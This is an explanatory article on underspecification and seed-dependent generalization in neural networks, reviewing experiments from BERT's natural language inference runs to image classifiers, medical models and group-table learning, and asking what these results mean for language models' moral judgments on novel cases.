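# Underspecification and seed-dependent generalization in neural networks, and what they imply for moral verdicts on unprecedented cases

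## What does it mean for training to leave a network's behaviour undetermined?

A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that score about the same on the usual test, where inputs resemble the training data. Which model a developer gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the order of the training examples. On other kinds of input, the models' average scores can differ greatly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing a network's starting state or the order of its data left accuracy on familiar inputs unchanged, but often shifted accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by 10% or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90%.

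*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) brought the term into general use. The paper, available as a preprint since 2020, documents underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

### How developers train and test a network

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and together the weights determine the network's output for any input. Nobody sets the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, to improve its performance.

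The algorithm measures how bad a mistake is with the loss, a number that is small when the output is close to the right answer and large when it is far off. For example, a network might take a photograph of a skin lesion and output a 0.7 probability that the lesion is cancerous. A common form of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is about 0.36 if the doctor's label is "cancer" and about 1.2 if it is "harmless". For every weight, the algorithm calculates which direction of change would lower the loss on a small batch of examples, and it moves the weight slightly that way. It repeats this with the next batch, often making many passes through the data.

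Developers usually begin this procedure with randomly chosen weights, and they shuffle the examples. Many also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step. A computer generates these "random" numbers by a fixed formula from an initial number, the random seed, so developers get the same draws each time unless they change the seed. A run is one complete training of a network, together with the network it produces.

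*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts developers' decisions into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. A developer makes an intentional choice by adding a term to the loss to make a model fairer, for example, and a conventional one by using a popular architecture without checking that it suits the task. The review's standard example of an arbitrary choice is the seed, because no one can predict how a given seed will affect the finished model.

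The seed does not determine everything about training. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes 24 trainings of an image generator with every random draw held the same. Large networks train on several processors at once, and the order in which the computer adds their results can vary. Because computers round, a different order gives a very slightly different sum. These differences grew during training until the finished networks' weights differed by 5 to 6%, and by 33% in one run. The spread in measured image quality still came mainly from the intended random draws, so the seed is a reasonable though imperfect way to control the chance in training.

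Before training a network, developers set aside some of the data to test it on afterwards. The score on this held-out test shows whether the network has learned something general or has only memorised its training examples. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, credit the practice with much of the field's success. But the test examples are in-distribution, which means they come from the same source, in the same way, as the training data. If all the training photographs come from one clinic's camera, so do the test photographs. A picture from another clinic with another camera is out-of-distribution, because its source differs from that of the training data in at least one respect. The held-out score doesn't directly measure how the network will perform on such pictures, whether the difference is slight or enormous.

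Developers train large language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns from an immense body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions or answers that people have rated. Chance affects both stages. Because pretraining costs so much, researchers who want many runs often start them all from one pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning seed, so the runs share most of their training.

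### Many networks with one score

A training pipeline comprises everything that turns data into a trained network: the architecture, the data, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the settings, and the rule for choosing the final model. Let P stand for the training distribution, the source from which both training and test examples come. The expected loss of a network f is its average loss over that source:

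R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with each input x and its correct answer y coming from P.

D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of networks that the pipeline could return and whose expected loss is close to the best attainable. A pipeline is underspecified when F* contains many distinct networks. It returns one of them, and the choice is arbitrary with respect to expected loss. Statisticians call such a set a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film of conflicting testimonies. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines it as all models whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest.

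The expected loss R(f) is an average over inputs from P, weighted by how often they occur. An input that never occurs under P has no weight in the average, so two networks can give opposite answers to it and still have the same R(f). Rare inputs have almost no weight. If one photograph in 100,000 shows a certain unusual lesion, a network that gets every such lesion wrong loses only a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy, which is far too little for an ordinary test to detect.

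Two networks are "distinct" only if they behave differently. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs, and a network has a vast number of these harmless duplicates. The size of the set also doesn't determine how much its members disagree. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the data order and the dropout separately. Varying the starting weights often gave fewer networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed more on individual inputs than the members of larger sets did.

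Philosophers have pointed out for centuries that any finite body of data is consistent with infinitely many rules, and no one concludes from this that learning is hopeless. Underspecification is not a trivial consequence of that point, because F* includes only the networks that a particular pipeline could actually return, and the architecture and the optimizer rule out most of the mathematically possible ones. Whether the remaining networks behave alike on new inputs is an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by training the same network repeatedly with different seeds.

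D'Amour and Heller describe the practical problem as a gap between the requirements a developer has in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The developer of the skin-lesion network wants it to work on every skin type and with every camera, but the pipeline enforces only accuracy on held-out photographs. F* may well contain a network that meets all of the developer's requirements, but nothing in the procedure favours it, so training can return a different one even when the code has no bugs.

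### Structural failure and stress tests

A network can also fail on new inputs for reasons unrelated to the seed. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious lesion with ink before they photograph it. If the training photographs come from clinics that do this, ink is correlated with cancer, and a network that responds to ink will score better than one that ignores it. The held-out photographs contain the same ink, so relying on it raises the test score too. D'Amour and colleagues treat cases of this kind as structural failures, in which doing well on the training distribution conflicts with doing what the developer wants. We would therefore expect every run to learn to use the ink and to do badly at a clinic that marks no lesions. Changing the seed won't fix this, so the developer has to change the data or the objective.

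Underspecification involves no such conflict. Suppose that either the shape and colour of the lesions or the ink alone is enough for a near-perfect score. Then F* contains networks that rely on the lesions, networks that rely on the ink, and networks that rely on both, all with about the same expected loss. Only some training runs will produce a network that works well at the new clinic.

Comparing several training runs can help distinguish underspecification from a structural fault. If ten runs all score 95% on the held-out test and all fall to about 70% at the new clinic, the likely fault is structural. If they all score 95% on the test but range from 60% to 94% at the clinic, the variation is a sign of underspecification. Real results often show both problems, with a lower average and a wider spread. Variation between runs proves that the pipeline could have returned a model that behaves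 differently, but ten matching runs don't rule this out, because changing the seed may reach only a small part of F*.

To see the variation at all, one needs a stress test, an evaluation built to reveal behaviour that an in-distribution test cannot show. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A stratified test splits ordinary test data into groups, for instance by skin type, and scores each group separately, so that a poor result in a small group no longer disappears in the average.
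- A shifted test uses data from a different source, such as a new camera, or deliberately blurs or pixelates the images.
- A contrastive test changes one feature of an input and compares the outputs before and after. A tester might replace "he" with "she" in a sentence about a doctor and check whether the model's answer moves.

For each kind of stress test, someone has to decide beforehand which behaviour matters, and a test of how a model handles different cameras won't show how it handles different skin types. In every field where D'Amour and colleagues ran such tests, from image classifiers to language models built on the pretrained network BERT, training runs that looked equivalent on the standard test behaved differently on the stress tests.

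### A worked example: forecasting an epidemic

Neural networks have too many weights for anyone to see the set F* directly. D'Amour and colleagues therefore also use a model with only two adjustable numbers, the standard textbook model of an epidemic. It divides a population into the share S who can still catch the disease, the share I who have it now, and the share who have recovered or died. One number, β, is the rate of transmission: how many people an infected person infects per day when nearly everyone is still susceptible. The other, D, is the average number of days an infection lasts. The infected share changes at the rate

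dI/dt = βSI − I/D,

where the first term counts new infections and the second counts infections that end.

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) derives this result in the same way. We can therefore estimate the difference between β and 1/D from early case counts, but learn almost nothing about either one alone. A disease with a high β and a short duration can grow exactly as quickly as one with a lower β and a longer duration.

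The settings β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, which doubles the number of infected people about every three and a half days. In a city of a million with 100 people initially infected, both settings predict between 730 and 740 infected people after ten days. No real case count is precise enough to separate them. A forecaster who held out three of the ten days and then predicted them would also find both settings excellent.

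The later course depends on the product of the two numbers, R0 = β × D, the number of people whom one infected person infects at the beginning of the epidemic. As Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, explains, infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, because from then on each case leads to less than one new case. Dividing the equation for I by the one for S, which is dS/dt = −βSI, shows that I + S − (ln S)/R0 stays constant throughout. At the start this quantity is practically 1. Setting S = 1/R0 then gives the infected share at the peak:

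peak = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0.

| | β = 0.3, D = 10 | β = 0.7, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R0 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Share infected at the peak | about 30% | about 4.5% |
| Share infected by the end | about 94% | about 51% |

The city of a million would have to choose between planning for 300,000 people ill at once and planning for 45,000, because the data from the first ten days support both forecasts equally.

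The forecast depends on where the fitting starts. All pairs of β and D that satisfy β − 1/D = 0.2 fit the early counts about equally well. These pairs form a curve, and a procedure that improves an initial guess step by step stops where it reaches that curve. In the demonstration by D'Amour and colleagues, the starting value of D determined the forecast, much as the starting weights can determine which member of F* a network becomes.

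More counts from the same early days would give a more exact growth rate but leave the peak as uncertain as before. Doctors could resolve that uncertainty by observing how long patients stay infectious. If it is ten days, then D is 10 and β has to be 0.3. A structural failure is a different problem, in which no pair of values fits the whole course of the epidemic. That would happen if the city closed its schools halfway through, because the model assumes that β and D never change.

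Developers want language models to give sound moral judgments on cases that nobody foresaw. Anthropic, for example, wrote in January 2026 that it wants its Claude models to "exercise good judgment across a wide range of novel situations". Suppose several models, each from a separate run of the same training pipeline, give the same verdicts on every familiar moral question. Would they still agree on an unprecedented case, one that combines morally relevant features in a way the training data never did? If they did, would their agreement be a reason to think the verdict right?

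## How far do networks that differ only in their seed diverge on new inputs?

Researchers have measured the divergence mostly on tasks such as grammar and image recognition, where people rarely dispute the right answer. On some unfamiliar inputs, runs with nearly identical test scores differ by more than 60 percentage points. On others, they hardly differ or all fail. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than today's, so their numbers don't describe current models.

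### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Each run started with the same pretrained weights and an untrained output layer, the classifier. The runs differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

The task was natural language inference. The network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It should output "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For instance, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training examples came from MNLI, a standard dataset of such pairs with their correct labels.

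All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs. On average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526, and exactly half were right on only eight.

A run with 84% accuracy disagrees with the dataset's label on about 1,570 of these pairs, and a third of those are the 526 pairs on which all 100 runs disagreed with it. Some of the 526 require counting, or knowledge of the world, such as the fact that nodding is not shaking one's head. Others have doubtful labels, so the runs were not necessarily wrong. In one pair, the premise is that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis is that a report gave this figure. The label is "entailment", but there is no report in the premise, so "neutral" would arguably be right.

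McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a stress test that targets shortcuts. In MNLI, a premise usually entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its own words, so a network can do well by outputting "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. This "lexical overlap heuristic" works for "The actors that danced encouraged the author", which entails "The actors encouraged the author", but fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS also covers two narrower heuristics, one for hypotheses that are an unbroken string of words from the premise and one for hypotheses that are a complete grammatical unit within it.

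For each heuristic, HANS has one category of sentences where it works and one where it fails, which makes six categories. HANS treats "contradiction" and "neutral" as a single answer, so random guessing scores 50%. Five of the six categories were fairly stable across runs. Every run scored at least 93% in the three where the heuristics work. Where the narrower heuristics fail, every run did badly, with scores of 1 to 14% for one and 3 to 24% for the other. The exception was the category where lexical overlap fails. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, and it varied even more on some of the five constructions in the category:

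| Construction | A false inference of this kind | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
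| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On the swapped sentences, the worst run rejected none of the false inferences and the best rejected 66.2%. Every run still accepted at least 93% of the true inferences with the same overlap of words, so the better runs weren't rejecting inferences indiscriminately. They had learned something about who did what to whom that their MNLI scores didn't show.

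Every run failed on the passive sentences, which suggests a cause that all the runs share, such as the training data or the pretrained weights. Accuracy also varied somewhat within the categories whose averages were stable. For example, "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" doesn't imply that the senators ran, and accuracy on sentences of this form ranged from 14% to 70% across runs. The divergence researchers find therefore depends on how finely they divide the test. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) averaged over all of HANS and found a gap of only about four points between the best and worst of ten runs.

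Similar results already existed for artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Weber and colleagues, who trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All of them scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but their scores on the most variable of the unfamiliar tests ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. Weber's team had deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training data, whereas MNLI consists of natural language and nobody designed it to leave a grammatical rule undetermined. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many low points where training can end, and they expected more variation if someone also repeated BERT's pretraining with new seeds.

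### Images, stereotypes and hospital records

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* extended the evidence to several other fields. In each one, D'Amour and colleagues changed only the seed or another detail that should not matter, confirmed that scores on ordinary tests stayed about equal, and then ran stress tests.

For images, they trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a set of photographs of objects from 1,000 categories. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times, always starting from the same version, which had already been trained on 300 million images. They stress-tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially degraded copies of the ImageNet test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets,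 the standard deviation between runs in percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the runs lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

| Test | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
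| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. Their standard deviation of 2.4 points would put the best and worst of 50 runs roughly ten points apart. But pixelation lowered the average by 56 points, so most of the loss in accuracy was common to all runs. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 under every kind of degradation, but its runs varied more on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. Size may have a different effect in language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that larger models with different seeds become more similar again late in training, while smaller ones never do.

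On average, two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of new inputs, because ObjectNet shares only 113 categories with ImageNet, and those categories are hard. The runs already disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same categories. They were also wrong on three quarters of the ObjectNet images, and two networks that are both wrong can easily choose different wrong labels. For BiT, the disagreement rates were 6.4% on ImageNet, 9.4% on ImageNet photographs of the shared categories and 25.3% on ObjectNet.

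D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed, as McCoy's team had proposed. They pretrained a 340-million-weight version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times, for 100 runs per task. On MNLI, all 100 runs had accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their HANS scores again varied widely, and part of that variation depended on which pretrained network a run started from.

The researchers used the same design to examine gender stereotypes. In one task, the networks rated how similar two sentences are in meaning. The researchers compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for many other professions. They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. Across the 100 runs, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 (0 means no linear relation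 and 1 a perfect one), although all the runs matched human similarity ratings about equally well. Some runs rated "a man" as a poor match for a receptionist or nurse and "a woman" as a poor match for a mechanic or carpenter, while others did so far less.

Another task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Across seeds, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of system, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the system. Runs from the same pretrained network tended to have similar correlations, which suggests that pretraining partly determined them. These tests measure associations between words, so they don't show how a network would judge a moral question.

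In the hospital example, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks on the records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury, which doctors diagnose from blood tests, up to 48 hours ahead. The time of a test is itself informative, because staff do routine tests in the morning and order extra ones when a patient worries them. A hospital with different routines would produce different patterns. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis, the networks' performance fell and varied more from network to network.

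The 15 networks in that comparison had three different designs, so they differed in more than their seeds. But the researchers also closely compared two networks that differed only in their seeds. The shift changed one network's risk estimates much more than the other's, and most of the decisions it reversed in the two networks concerned different patients or different moments. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without any time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. The task doesn't require a network to depend on the time of day, and how much it does so is partly a matter of chance.

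### Divergence or noise?

Test scores would vary somewhat between runs even if all the networks were equally good. If two students know the same amount and guess when they are unsure, one may score higher on an exam through lucky guesses, and a new exam could easily reverse the order. Similarly, a higher test score means that one network is better than another only if the advantage would persist on new examples from the same source.

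Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, investigated how much of the usual variation is luck of this kind. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories. The runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half to check whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other, as they should if some seeds produced better networks. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

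Jordan explains this with a simple model. Let ε_i be the share of runs that get test example i wrong, and n the number of examples. If an error on one example makes errors on the others neither more nor less likely, the variance of the error rate between runs is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

For CIFAR-10 the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Any excess over the prediction comes from examples that tend to go wrong together. Jordan proved that the excess variance, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the runs' true error rates, the rates they would have on unlimited fresh data. The estimated standard deviation of the true rates was only 0.033 points. For 1,000 ImageNet runs it was 0.034 points, compared with 0.118 in the raw scores.

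These results suggest that training a network many times and keeping the run with the best test score usually just picks a lucky run. They also cast doubt on claims that one method beats another by a fraction of a point. But they don't count against underspecification, which concerns differences on unfamiliar inputs. When Jordan tested the ImageNet runs on data from other sources, the estimated true standard deviation of accuracy rose to 0.179 points on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. By his calculation, a set of 50 runs will on average include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than one point.

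A spread of 0.2 or 0.3 points is real but small enough for a developer to ignore for many purposes. The largest effects in the earlier experiments are far greater than independent errors could produce. By the same formula, the variance from independent errors is at most p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average accuracy, whatever the individual ε_i are. The average BERT run got 19% of the 1,000 HANS sentences with swapped subject and object right, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. McCoy's team observed 17. For ResNet-50 on 50,000 pixelated images, the limit is about 0.18 points, and the observed standard deviation was 2.4.

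The HANS result is so far above the limit because its sentences resemble one another. A network that handles one swap correctly will probably handle others correctly too, so hundreds of answers can change together. On several stress tests, Zhou and colleagues found that correlated errors contributed far more to the variance than independent ones. The same tests were unstable for BERT and two other pretrained models, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the most extreme case, the standard deviation was 27 times that on the ordinary test, after adjusting for the number of examples. The differences between runs aren't an accident of which sentences were tested, because a network that fails on a pattern will also fail on the next thousand sentences built on it. But a thousand sentences built on one pattern cover little of the language, so the percentages can make the differences look more dramatic than they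 are.

To distinguish underspecification from noise, D'Amour and colleagues checked how large the variation between runs was, whether ordinary test scores predicted it, and whether the runs differed systematically. The size of the variation is enough to show underspecification for pixelated images, but many of their other results depend on the other two checks.

The networks with the best ordinary scores mostly did not do best on the stress tests, so a developer could not rely on ordinary scores to choose between them. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, and for the degraded images none of the correlations differed clearly from zero. Ordinary scores do carry some information about some kinds of unfamiliar input, since the correlation was 0.47 for BiT on ObjectNet and about 0.4 for tests in which the MNLI sentences contained spelling errors.

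Accuracy on one stress test is also a poor predictor of accuracy on another. Jordan compared accuracy on five image collections across his 1,000 ImageNet runs. Only two collections, both containing many sketches, showed a notable correlation, and accuracy on one accounted for 14% of the variation in the other. For every other pair the figure was below 1%. Developers can't look for a seed that is good in general, because a run that is accurate on sketches may be inaccurate on photographs of objects in odd positions.

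D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests to check whether the runs differed systematically. For ObjectNet, they calculated how much the accuracies would vary if the errors were distributed randomly among the networks. The probability of chance alone producing a spread as wide as the one they observed was 0.002 for ResNet-50 and less than 0.001 for BiT. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the probabilities were 0.203 and 0.474, so the variation there could easily be due to chance, as Jordan later confirmed with many more runs.

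The evidence from medical images is weaker because there were only ten runs of each network and the groups of images were small. One network detected diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues tested it on 287 photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. They measured the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. This probability varied more between runs for the new camera than on the standard test of 3,712 photographs. Smaller samples give noisier results, but the difference remained after they allowed for this (p = 0.007). They also compared how well the predicted probabilities from two runs matched the actual frequency of disease. The two runs were nearly identical on this measure for the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one.

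The other medical network classified skin conditions. Its accuracy appeared to vary more between runs within some skin types than overall, which would mean that the seed affects how fair a network is to patients with different skin types. To check this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured how much accuracy varied within the resulting random groups. For three of the four skin types they tested, the variation was consistent with chance, with p-values of 0.29, 0.42 and 0.54. For the remaining type, with 798 images, the p-value was 0.03. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time. They call the analysis exploratory, and it is at most weak evidence that the seed affects fairness.

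Their conclusions about pretraining also rest on only five pretrained networks. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, published 25 separately pretrained versions of BERT so that others could study such effects more reliably. They also provided a statistical method for estimating how uncertain an average score is, given the limited number of both seeds and test examples. The method draws 25 networks at random from the 25, with repeats allowed, draws a new set of test examples in the same way, calculates the average score, and repeats the process many times. The result applies to the average over all seeds, so a developer who has trained a single network still has to test that network.

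### Equal scores, different answers

Two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If each gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, they might miss the same 20 and never disagree, or have no misses in common and disagree on 40. The CIFAR-10 networks, which had practically the same true accuracy, disagreed on about 5% of the test images. When Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else, the finished networks disagreed on 5.14% of the images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds.

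Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured such disagreement in language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (about 350 million weights) and Llama 3.2 (about 3.2 billion) with ten seeds each on a dozen language tasks. For every pair of runs, they calculated how often the two gave the same answer and how often both were right.

The contrast is clearest on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task. Llama's average accuracy was 80.1%, with a standard deviation of only 0.57 points across seeds, yet two runs gave the same answer only 86.7% of the time. Both were right on 73.5% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 13.2%. Answers were more stable on larger and easier tasks. For example, two Llama runs agreed 96.6% of the time on recognising duplicate questions.

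For Llama, Bui and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. On most tasks Llama's accuracy varied less between seeds than RoBERTa's, but its individual answers weren't consistently more stable. The largest variation in RoBERTa's accuracy probably came from runs in which training failed, since the task RTE appears in both benchmark collections they used, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points in one and 1.5 in the other.

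All of these tests were in-distribution, so individual answers can depend on the seed even on familiar kinds of questions. A patient or loan applicant receives one answer from one network, and an equally accurate network trained with another seed might have given that person the opposite answer.

In these experiments, runs disagreed with one another less often than they were wrong. The BERT runs disagreed on 7% of the MNLI pairs but were wrong on 16%, at least according to the labels. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet the figures were 16% and 24%, and for Llama on MultiRC they were 13% and 20%. Suppose instead that whenever 30% of runs label an image "cat", 30% of such images really do show cats, and that the same holds for every other label and percentage. Then, as Jordan shows in a simplified proof of an earlier theorem, the average disagreement between two runs equals their average error rate,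 but the networks in these experiments didn't meet that condition.

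## Why does the seed decide how a network generalizes?

Chance determines the properties of a network that the training data leave open. We can follow this process exactly in a model with only two weights. Larger networks often learn one of a few distinct rules, and the seed influences which one. The seed matters most when neither the data nor the network's design strongly favours one rule.

### A model with two weights

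Suppose a model takes two numbers, x1 and x2, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2.

In the skin-lesion example, x1 might measure how irregular a lesion is and x2 how much ink surrounds it, both relative to the average. A positive output means "cancer" and a negative one means "harmless". Suppose the two features are always equal in the training data, so that every training example has the form (x, x), and the correct output is x. The model's output is then (w1 + w2)x, which is correct on every example, including every held-out one, as long as w1 + w2 = 1.

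Take half the squared error, ½(f − y)², as the loss, where y is the target. The gradient, which tells the algorithm how the loss changes with each weight, has two components:

∂/∂w1 = (f − y)x1 and ∂/∂w2 = (f − y)x2.

Since x1 = x2, the gradient's two components are equal, so each step adds the same amount to both weights. Training therefore changes their sum until it reaches 1 but never changes their difference, w1 − w2, no matter how long it runs or how many examples of this kind it uses.

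Two runs with different starting weights show the consequence:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0.3, −0.1) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| Starting sum | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Amount training adds to each weight | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Final weights | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Output on the familiar input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output on the new input (1, −1) | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The new input is an irregular lesion with little ink around it. Run A classifies it as cancer and run B as harmless, although no test on familiar inputs could distinguish the two runs.

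If d is the difference between the starting weights, the final weights are (1 + d)/2 and (1 − d)/2, and the output on any input is

f(x) = (x1 + x2)/2 + d(x1 − x2)/2.

The data determine the first term, so it is the same in every run. The second term is zero whenever the features are equal, and it is d on the input (1, −1). If the seed draws both starting weights independently from the same bell curve, d is positive in half of all runs, and those runs answer "cancer".

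In this model the order of the examples has no effect, because every example moves the weights along the same line, but in real networks it does matter. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found that the two sources of chance, data order and starting weights, had about equal effects on how networks handled unfamiliar inputs.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, removes the dependence on d. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The data keep pushing the sum back towards 1, but nothing restores the difference, so it shrinks towards 0. Every run ends near (0.5, 0.5) and outputs about 0 on the new input. If only the lesion matters, this shared answer is still wrong, because the right weights would be (1, 0) and the right output 1.

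*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in image classifiers. The researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and varied the overall size of its starting weights, with ten seeds for each size. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, even though the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training examples in every case. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left the gap almost unchanged. The gap disappeared with a standard, well-tuned recipe that used larger steps, weight decay and altered copies of the images.

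Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, also removed most of the gap. It would not help in the two-weight model, because both weights always have the same gradient and so get the same steps. The simple model therefore leaves out some of the ways real training can erase the effect of the starting weights. But Das and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights and averaged over seeds, so they did not show that a training recipe that erases the effect of size also erases the effect of the particular random draw.

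### Two ways to complete a multiplication table

In the two-weight model, the final weights can fall anywhere along a line. In many tasks, the possible outcomes are more like separate rules, and an experiment in pure mathematics shows this clearly. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third and obeys a few laws. The results of the operation can be written in a table, like a multiplication table.

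The groups Z3 × Z2 and S3 each have six elements, which we can write as pairs (h, k), where h is 0, 1 or 2 and k is 0 or 1. In Z3 × Z2, we combine two elements by adding their h values and adding their k values, starting again from 0 after the highest value. S3 describes the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, where h counts rotations by a third of a turn and k records whether the triangle has been turned over. Turning it over reverses the direction of later rotations, so when the first element has k = 1, we subtract the second h instead of adding it. Otherwise the rule is the same. For example, combining (1, 1) with (1, 0) gives (2, 1) in Z3 × Z2 but (0, 1) in S3.

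The two tables agree on 24 of the 36 pairs: the 18 whose first element has k = 0, and six more whose first element has k = 1 and whose second has h = 0, since adding and subtracting zero give the same result. A network trained on these 24 pairs could fit them perfectly and fill in the other 12 cells according to either group, or without following any rule. With six possible entries per cell, there are 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, ways to complete the table.

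Researchers ran this experiment with larger groups. S5 consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and A5 × Z2 is a different group of the same size. If their elements are matched suitably, the two groups' tables agree on 7,920 of 14,400 pairs, or 55%. The researchers trained 100 small networks on exactly those pairs, changing only the seed for the starting weights. About 4% of the networks completed the table as S5 and about 6% as A5 × Z2. The remaining 90% or so memorised the training pairs and followed neither group on the others. So few networks learned a group that the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be due to chance.

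A larger experiment with 10,000 networks did reveal a bias toward one group. The networks learned the pairs on which S4, the group of rearrangements of four objects, agrees with A4 × Z2. Of these networks, 6.5% completed the table as S4, 0.5% as A4 × Z2, and 93% as neither. S4 was 13 times as common as A4 × Z2, but some seeds still led to A4 × Z2.

An ordinary test would not have revealed this. In the S5 experiment, networks trained on a random 60% of the shared pairs always got the remaining shared pairs right. They disagreed only on pairs for which the two groups give different results.

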